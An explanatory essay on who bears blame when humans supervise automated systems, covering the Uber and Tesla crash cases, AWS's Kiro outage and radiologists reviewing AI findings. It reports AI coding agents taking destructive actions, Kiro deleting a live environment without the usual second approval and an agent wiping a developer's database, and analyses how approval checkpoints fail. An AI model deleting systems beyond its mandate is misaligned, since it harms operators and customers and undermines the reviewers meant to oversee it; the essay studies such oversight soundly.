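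Uber was at fault even if the safety driver was too. The company employed 254 operators at its Tempe site, and its disciplinary records showed that some were bound to stop paying attention. It needed a test programme that was reasonably safe even when one did. Operators often met jaywalkers and were trained to expect them, but Uber's software did not allow for jaywalking. A driver who was only daydreaming might also have missed Herzberg, and the car would still have held back from braking.

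About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert sounded only a fifth of a second before impact. Alerting her when the software first recognized the emergency would have given her only one more second, so recognizing the danger earlier or sounding a chime when she looked away would have been more useful.

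Uber and Vasquez were both at fault, and it is hard to accept that only Vasquez ended up with a criminal record. Polk may still have been right about the law, because a crime requires much worse conduct than ordinary negligence. Uber's failings were a series of decisions about staffing, software and supervision, each made for a business or engineering reason, and criminal law is easier to apply to one person watching television.

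### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame in a similar case. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers the car and keeps its distance from others but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. He killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

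McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Exlitem, a litigation website, reports the total damages, from which the two shares can be calculated.

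| | Total damages | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the verdict as a warning to Tesla that its strategy of blaming the driver might not persuade juries.

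Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

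The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, defends the manufacturer. It argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that everyone knew Autopilot required attention. It also argues that the missing features were not customary in the industry in 2019, and that a car that braked for objects beside the road might brake for nothing and cause a rear-end collision. Finally, it argues that companies will add fewer safety technologies if adding one exposes them to liability for omitting others.

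The concern about false braking is fair, and Uber shared it when it programmed its one-second delay. But it doesn't apply to a camera that watches the driver, which Uber's test cars had by December 2018, four months before the Key Largo crash. That doesn't prove the technology was ready for ordinary cars, but it weakens the argument that the plaintiffs were relying on hindsight.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla does not deserve punishment because the jury held the driver, McGee, mainly responsible and because Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible. The first reason is weak, since punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant itself behaved, and McGee's carelessness doesn't change that.

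Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argues that only its own $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages counts, which would set the cap at about $128 million and cut the $200 million punitive award by $72 million. If the full $129 million counts, the cap would be $387 million and the punitive award could stand.

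### Percentages instead of a culprit

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages add up to 100. It could therefore find McGee twice as responsible as Tesla and still hold the company liable for its share. If the jury had been allowed to choose only one culprit, it would presumably have chosen McGee, and Tesla would have paid nothing.

Criminal courts decide whether each defendant is guilty of their own offence, rather than dividing guilt this way. A court could therefore in principle have convicted both Vasquez and Uber. But it cannot put a company's share of the blame on record if prosecutors never charge the company.

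Dividing fault has drawbacks. The percentages don't come from a formula, and another jury might have given Tesla 20% or 50%. Each ten percentage points is worth $12.9 million before punitive damages. Defendants in Florida generally pay only their own share, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla, and few individuals could pay that much.

A company can owe much more under the same split of fault when the careless person is its employee. Suppose Herzberg's family had gone to trial and the jury had put 20% of the fault on Herzberg, 50% on Vasquez and 30% on Uber. The family's damages would have been reduced by 20%. Uber would normally have owed the other 80%, because an employer is vicariously liable for its employee's share. Tesla was not McGee's employer, so it was not liable in this way for his 67%.

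For AI agents, this means a reviewer's sign-off can move the cost of a mistake from one company to another. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to a careless reviewer employed by the deployer, 20% to the deployer itself and 30% to the developer. If each company pays only for its own share and its employees', the deployer pays 70%. An approval prompt may therefore protect the developer better than the deployer, because the more fault the jury assigns to the reviewer, the less remains for the developer. If the reviewer is a private customer, like McGee, the customer owes the 50%.

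### Safety drivers and reviewers of agents

A reviewer at an approval checkpoint chooses when to click, whereas Vasquez had to notice the danger without any prompt and react within seconds. Research showing that people monitor automation badly is therefore a weaker excuse for rubber-stamping than for missing a hazard on the road, unless a quota or a long queue leaves the reviewer too little time.

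In another respect the reviewer is worse off than Vasquez, who only had to look through the windscreen to see what the software had misclassified. The danger in an agent's action can be hidden by a permission prompt even from someone who reads every word, and a reviewer who missed an error for that reason would deserve far less blame than Vasquez.

Some people who supervise agents have a job much closer to the safety driver's. A developer might let a coding agent run without stopping for approval, and be expected to watch its output and interrupt when necessary. The agent may finish deleting a database before the developer looks up. If an employer counts this as human oversight, the NTSB's findings apply almost directly. The developer's attention will fade as the agent gets better, and the employer needs another safeguard for when that happens.

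The findings about supervision apply to approving AI agents' actions as well as to safety driving. Telling reviewers to read every request carefully does little if nobody checks that they do, as with Uber's phone ban. An employer can use approval logs to see which reviewers are clicking too fast, just as Uber could have used its cameras to see which drivers were looking down. After an accident, an employer that kept those logs but never examined them would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about the problem.

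## Amazon's Kiro outage and sign-off by senior engineers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, normally had a second person approve changes to live systems, but in December 2025 an AI agent made a change without that approval. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that AWS had launched that July and also sells to customers. The change interrupted service in mainland China for Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending.

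### Two accounts of the December outage

Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported the outage in the *Financial Times* article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, relying on four people familiar with the outage and on other employees. Amazon quickly published a rebuttal.

| | Rosner-Uddin's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, "specifically misconfigured access controls" |
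| Scale | A 13-hour interruption to one system | One service in one of 39 regions, and no customer inquiries |
| Part played by AI | Engineers let the agent work "without intervention" | A coincidence; any developer tool or manual action could cause the same problem |
| Approval | The engineers did not require the usual second approval | Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
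| Second AWS outage | An earlier one involved another Amazon AI tool | "Entirely false" |

Amazon accepts that there was a second incident but disputes where it happened. It first told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

Both incidents were much smaller than the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took ChatGPT offline. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so the company does sometimes name software as the cause.

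### How the agent got past the second approval

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions for actions such as reading a log or deleting a database. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. When an agent with an engineer's role tries to delete an environment (the servers, settings and data that a service runs on), AWS checks whether the role allows it. The check is the same whether a person or a program chose to delete the environment.

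By default, Kiro asks the engineer running it for authorization before it acts, and a colleague normally has to approve the change as well. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* also gives two human sign-offs as the usual requirement. Presumably the engineer's role had permission to change the live system directly, so the change could go ahead without the colleague's approval.

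Amazon hasn't explained what happened at the first approval. The engineer may have clicked "yes" to a request to delete the environment, just as most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved planted commands. Or the engineer may have let the agent run without approval prompts. A senior AWS employee's phrase "without intervention" fits the second possibility better.

### User error and system design

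Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But few engineers would try to fix a live service that way, and one who was considering it would probably ask somebody first. The outage required both the role's permissions and the agent's choice to delete the environment, and under negligence law, one harm can have several such causes.

The system's design also contributed. Amazon gave agents whatever permissions their operators had, and the second approval worked only if somebody had set up each role correctly. In a company with thousands of engineers, some roles will be set up incorrectly. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

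Amazon combined the two explanations three weeks after its first rebuttal, when it wrote about a different incident that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". That would also be a fair description of the December outage.

"User error" also leaves open which user made the error, since the person who set up the role may not be the one who ran Kiro. Amazon has not named the engineer, and none of the coverage mentions punishment. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) still accuses the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool. Quinn, a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills, points out that AWS usually handles ordinary outages with a terse notice and, if they are bad enough, a summary. He could not recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage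 of an outage.

His suspicion is reasonable, because Amazon sells Kiro. Blaming the user protects the product's reputation, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, although the engineer blamed here is unnamed. Blaming the engineer would protect Amazon less against a customer's claim for damages, since vicarious liability would still apply. The "user error" label could matter more to companies that buy Kiro, because if Kiro deletes one of their systems, Amazon could blame their employee in the same way.

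### The briefing note on the retail outages

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from checking out. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional.

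The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also said that safeguards for some new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Treadwell added that junior and mid-level engineers need someone more senior to approve any change they make with AI's help.

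Roytburg, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. The reference could have been deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and no public document explains the deletion.

In its second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents discussed had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

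Much of the note and much of the rebuttal can both be true. Amazon's rebuttal covered outages over about a week, while the note covered a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025. A change can also be AI-assisted even if the AI tool wrote none of the code, as when an engineer changes a system on the tool's advice.

### What became of the sign-off rule

Amazon has confirmed that it made peer review mandatory for "production access" after the December outage and updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident. It has never confirmed the senior sign-off rule. The Decoder reported the rule as new, because Amazon's ordinary code reviews had not required special approval for AI-generated work, but the *Financial Times*'s wording could also describe an existing practice.

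A broader policy may explain part of the contradiction. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. Treadwell wrote that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site, wording that covers changes made with or without AI. Amazon could have tightened approval for everyone working on those systems and still truthfully denied a new rule for engineers who use AI. If the reset began in March, its 90 days ended in June.

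Later guidance put more weight on speed. Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026) lists the retail division's principles for building with AI, and none requires a senior engineer's approval. The closest, "No black boxes", requires every solution the division deploys to be auditable and traceable. An October memo, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, tells engineers to make AI part of their daily work as soon as possible.

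Kathy Kam, the Kiro team's head of engineering, said that by December 2026 one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). She said engineers should organize the work so that each agent can run "with as little interruption as possible". A sign-off rule would be hard to follow under these conditions. Kam's team belongs to AWS, though, and the reported rule applied to the retail business, so her account doesn't prove that Amazon dropped it.

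### What a senior reviewer adds

A senior engineer may know that a wiki page is years out of date, or that an environment takes hours to rebuild. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, quotes David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, on an AI assistant whose code looked perfectly valid but relied on false assumptions about the underlying system. The code might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the company's database. Someone who knows the system well is more likely to notice such a mistake, if they have time to look.

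It is unclear whether the reported rule would have prevented either known incident. Amazon hasn't disclosed the rank of the engineer in the December outage, and if the engineer was senior, the rule would not have required anyone else's approval. In the wiki incident, a senior reviewer might have seen only the proposed change, not the outdated page that led to it. The rule would also have covered a lot of work, since Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

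Amazon's targets imply far more changes to review. People Matters reports that, according to an internal document, Amazon expected most teams to triple the speed at which they release software and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold. In a pilot described in HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, retail teams that adopted new tools and working practices deployed a median of 4.5 times as many features per sprint (a short, fixed work period) as before.

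Suppose a senior engineer spends ten hours a week reviewing 20 changes. The table applies those growth rates to the number of changes, although a feature can contain several changes.

| Growth in volume | Changes per week | Minutes per change in 10 hours | Hours needed at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 times | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 4.5 times | 90 | 7 | 45 |
| 10 times | 200 | 3 | 100 |

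Reviewing 4.5 times the old volume with the same care takes more than a full working week. In *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, a talk about Amazon's own teams, Liguori (2026) acknowledged that faster coding shifts the bottleneck towards review.

Issues may grow faster than the number of changes. Nolan cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 proposed code changes, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. With 4.5 times as many changes, reviewers would face over seven times as many issues. CodeRabbit sells code review and the figure dates from December 2025, so it may overstate the problem with current models. But even if AI code were no worse than human code, reviewers would have seven minutes per change instead of thirty.

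Some of this extra work has already reached experienced staff. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, also cited by Nolan, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". These are self-reports and one anonymous remark, but they match what programmers say about permission prompts.

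Quinn's main objection to peer review is that Amazon has been laying off the people it needs to do the reviews. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg says the October cuts mostly affected middle managers, so it is unclear how many reviewers Amazon lost. Engineers told the *Financial Times* that the cuts had increased the number of urgent incidents they dealt with each day, but Amazon denied that the cuts had caused more outages.

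Agents can do part of the reviewing, and on Kam's team they already check and fix code. This saves the senior engineer time on routine mistakes. It helps less with mistakes that come from an outdated wiki, because a reviewing agent that reads the same page may accept the same bad advice.

### Who takes the blame after a sign-off

When a signature is required, the record names both the junior engineer who made a change and the senior engineer who approved it, and managers can question both if the change takes the site down. The signature would not change what Amazon owes an injured customer, so it mainly affects the two engineers' careers.

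The senior engineer would therefore share the blame with the junior engineer. Holding her responsible would be fair if she had half an hour per change and could refuse freely. If she had only three minutes per change, she would be in a moral crumple zone. She would also be under pressure to approve, because each refusal slows a team whose release speed Amazon's top executives track. The October memo calls counts of code changes a "deeply flawed" measure that could do harm as a target, but says they correlate well with results for now.

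This rule does not require the executives who set the release targets to sign anything. British financial regulation deals with that gap by making named senior managers answerable for their areas.

The second signature may also make the first person less careful. Suppose each engineer working alone would catch half of the dangerous changes. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, hardly better than one engineer working alone. Amazon could test which case is closer to its own by planting faults in changes and measuring how many the engineers catch.

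### Limiting the agent's permissions

The main alternative is to give the agent less power. Under the principle security engineers call least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Instead of borrowing the engineer's role, Kiro would have its own role, which could inspect a live system and draft changes but not delete anything there. The platform would reject every deletion request, however many the agent made. In December, the agent would have had to report back or try something milder.

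Giving the agent a separate role can also make the records fairer. If an agent acts under an engineer's credentials, the log may show the engineer as the author of a deletion that the agent chose. With separate roles, the log shows which of them acted, and an employer needs to know that before blaming anyone.

Somebody still has to set the limits correctly, and the December outage began with a mistake in setting up the engineer's role. That mistake would not have mattered if the agent had had a narrow role of its own. But limits that are too tight stop the agent from doing useful work and encourage engineers to ask for exceptions.

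Permission limits don't help when a permitted change is a bad one. The engineer who followed the outdated wiki was presumably allowed to make that change, and only someone who understood the change could have objected. Limits are better suited to preventing deletions, as an accident outside Amazon shows. Nolan tells the story of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who let Claude Code make and carry out changes to his website's infrastructure. A setup mistake on his new laptop made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to remove, and the agent deleted a database holding years of course data. He recovered it with help from AWS. A reviewer misled by the same mistake might well have approved the deletion, but a ban on deleting that database would have prevented it.

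A company can combine the two by limiting what agents do alone and saving human approval for the exceptions. Kam sorts product decisions into "two-way doors", which are easy to undo, and "one-way doors", which are hard to undo and get more scrutiny. Amazon could sort agents' actions the same way. If only two of the 90 weekly changes in the example were hard to undo, a senior engineer could spend half an hour on each. Agents could make the other 88 within their limits, and automated tests could check those changes.

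After the publicity around Kiro, a company that gives agents its engineers' full permissions would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a similar deletion. Giving agents a role with narrower permissions takes some work to set up and maintain, but far less than reading every change, so it is easier to justify requiring this precaution under Hand's test.

Amazon's remedy for the December outage, "mandatory peer review for production access", could be either kind of safeguard, and Amazon has not said which it meant. It may mean that a colleague checks who gets access and how broad that access is. Such reviews would be fairly rare and would address the mistake that Amazon says caused the outage. Quinn takes the phrase to mean that a colleague reviews every AI-generated change to a live system, which would leave reviewers with the workload in the table.

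## Radiologists who read scans with AI

Radiology has better evidence than software engineering on how people review AI output, including a randomized trial with more than 100,000 women. The software in these studies only scores or marks scans, so it is not an AI agent. But its findings normally have no effect until a radiologist signs a report, so the signature works as an approval checkpoint.

### Reading before or after the AI

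When a patient has a head scan, AI software may check the images for bleeding before anyone opens them. It can move the scan up the radiologist's worklist, mark the image or show a score. The radiologist reads the images, then writes and signs a report. If the AI has flagged something, the radiologist can accept the finding, reject it or ask for another test.

The hospital decides when the radiologist sees the AI's finding. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* distinguishes two arrangements. When the AI is a "second reader", radiologists make their usual systematic search before they see its marks. A "concurrent reader" shows its marks from the start, which may change how radiologists search.

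In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists each check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's answers immediately. The other had to record provisional answers first, and could revise them after seeing the AI's. Those who answered first took no longer overall. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their provisional answers.

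Reading first therefore protects a radiologist's independence, but it also means following less of the AI's good advice. The AI in this study was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that agreed with it more did only slightly better because it also copied the AI's mistakes. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings.

Radiologists also say that AI doesn't sway them once they have formed an opinion. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about an AI tool that detects bleeding in the brain. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Experiments with wrong advice show much more deference than the radiologists reported in this survey.

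### What wrong suggestions do to accuracy

The usual benchmark is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

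| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion in the set of 40 would have got 28 right, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to that set, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%, so even the best group did only slightly better than someone who copied every suggestion.

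These figures probably exaggerate the problem in a real clinic. A hospital probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong that often, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the results directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also never rated the scans without suggestions, a limit the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 scans may have been hard to rate even without the AI.

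A newer experiment, published in July 2026, compared how people read mammograms with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten people read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

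Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at these scans when they had the AI, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That is a small change for such a large fall in accuracy. Many readers may have looked in roughly the usual way and then dismissed a suspicion because the AI didn't share it, which would be automation bias more than complacency.

On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, Chen's readers gave the all-clear more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The tool showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. In one healthy case where the AI's highest score was 35 out of 100, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it.

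AI errors may mislead less experienced readers more easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy artery, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

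Experience helps, but it didn't prevent the problem in Dratsch's study. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists the safeguards Dratsch suggested: showing how confident the system is, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Researchers have tested training remedies in separate studies, mostly outside radiology. American radiologists are already highly accountable for their decisions.

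### The MASAI screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that system or to one in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, before the next round or within two years.

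| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women given the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

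Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no more false alarms. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial achieved its main aim, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity does not necessarily mean that women benefited. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred there (82 against 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done harm.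 Sensitivity would have risen in either case. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, which favours the first possibility.

### What the Swedish radiologists did differently

MASAI's results seem hard to reconcile with the experiments on wrong suggestions. This is partly because a good AI gives far less bad advice than Dratsch's simulated one, so its help outweighs the harm from occasional deference. The workflow was also more careful than having a radiologist look at a mark on a screen and sign off. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe it in detail in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

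The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. In earlier studies, that top tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found. If the same was true in MASAI, screening found cancer in roughly one in 18 of the double-read scans, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest. Among the double-read scans, cancers would then no longer have been the kind of rare target that reviewers tend to miss.

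Radiologists first read each scan without the AI's marks, then turned them on at the end. This is close to the second-reader arrangement, but the radiologists could see the risk score throughout, so their first look wasn't independent. The AI marked only the riskiest 30% or so of scans, to avoid distracting people with false alarms.

Other rules made it easier to act on a suspicion. Radiologists were told to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If they were unsure about a scan, they could refer it to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone, and 14 of the 16 in the trial had more than five.

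MASAI compared two whole systems, so it cannot show which of these features mattered. The riskiest is probably the single reading of low-scoring scans. If the AI misses a cancer, the only radiologist who reads the scan sees a low score, and Chen's readers did worst in that situation. The overall interval cancer rate suggests that such misses did not outweigh the benefits, but it doesn't show that they were rare.

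*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, used in a trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a joint meeting even if neither of them had seen a problem. This design prevents the AI from biasing the first readings, but the hospital doesn't save the time that MASAI saved because two radiologists still read every scan.

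Many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that the bar to starting is "rather low", since in principle it means adding the software to existing IT systems. Her own trial involved more than that, including separate worklists, rules about who could read alone and a place to take doubtful cases. The trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the results might not apply to other technologies or levels of experience.

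A hospital that adopted the whole workflow tested in MASAI could cite the trial as good evidence of reasonable care, even though the hospital had halved the number of readers for most scans. The trial would not be good evidence for a hospital that bought the software and cut the readers but let trainees read alone with the software's marks switched on. The trial also doesn't show what happens if managers fill the saved time with more scans. Workload limits for people who screen cervical smears are meant to prevent that problem.

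### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have studied how jurors judge a radiologist's mistake when AI was involved. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their first experiment, in which members of the public read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality and decided whether the radiologist was liable. One case involved a brain bleed. The other involved a chest abnormality, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death.

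Each participant read one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either caught the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants were harsher when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI than when both had missed the problem. Bernstein said in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that radiologists who disagreed with the AI also looked more liable than those who made the same mistake without AI. He suspects that people overestimate AI's accuracy.

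Disclosing error rates made participants more lenient. AJMC describes two such rates. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of scans it clears that do contain a problem. The false discovery rate can be high even for a good tool. If 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, a tool that catches 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy scans will raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 68% of its flags are wrong. A juror who doesn't know that figure may think a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag ignored an expert, without realizing that the radiologist has to overrule most of the tool's flags.

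*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up published in March 2026, tested whether the order of reading matters to jurors. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old in an emergency department. The AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous if the brain is bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage.

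In both versions, the radiologist overrode the same correct warning from the AI and made the same mistake. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Among participants told about one reading, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told about two.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That can't be quite right, because this radiologist rejected the AI's finding. Participants more likely gave credit for the extra effort, or saw the first reading as proof that the radiologist had formed an honest opinion. The researchers did not ask them why. AJMC (2026) notes that the study also did not test whether two readings help when the AI misses the problem too.

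Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an earlier experiment about a drug dose instead of a scan. A representative sample of 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score means less blame.

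| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 |

Participants judged doctors more favorably for giving standard care and for following the AI. A doctor who took the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose was rated slightly better than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Many legal scholars had expected the opposite, because malpractice law traditionally protects doctors who do what other doctors do. Tobia and colleagues predict that the incentive to follow AI will grow as its use becomes common.

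### Overriding, deferring and ordering another test

A radiologist who sees no bleeding in a scan that the AI flagged for bleeding takes a risk whether they override the flag or accept it. Overriding it will often be correct, but if it is wrong, the case resembles the one that mock jurors judged most harshly. Accepting it could keep a stroke patient from getting a drug they need. Having followed the AI is no defence either, because US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC.

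The radiologist can avoid the choice by ordering another test. The test will probably confirm the AI's finding if it was right, and nobody is likely to sue over an unnecessary test if it was wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the mock-juror studies, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, and that patients go through anxiety and follow-up tests as a result. With the tool in the example above, a radiologist who retested every flagged patient would order 95 unnecessary tests per 1,000 scans.

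So liability probably pushes radiologists towards over-testing more than towards deferring to the AI, at least when it flags something. When the AI flags nothing, radiologists have little legal reason to defer, because ordering a test on their own suspicion carries hardly any legal risk. Yet Chen's readers deferred most in these cases. Fear of a lawsuit will not correct that, because a reader whom the AI has reassured doesn't feel at risk. A hospital could end up over-testing the patients its AI flags and missing too many cancers among those it clears.

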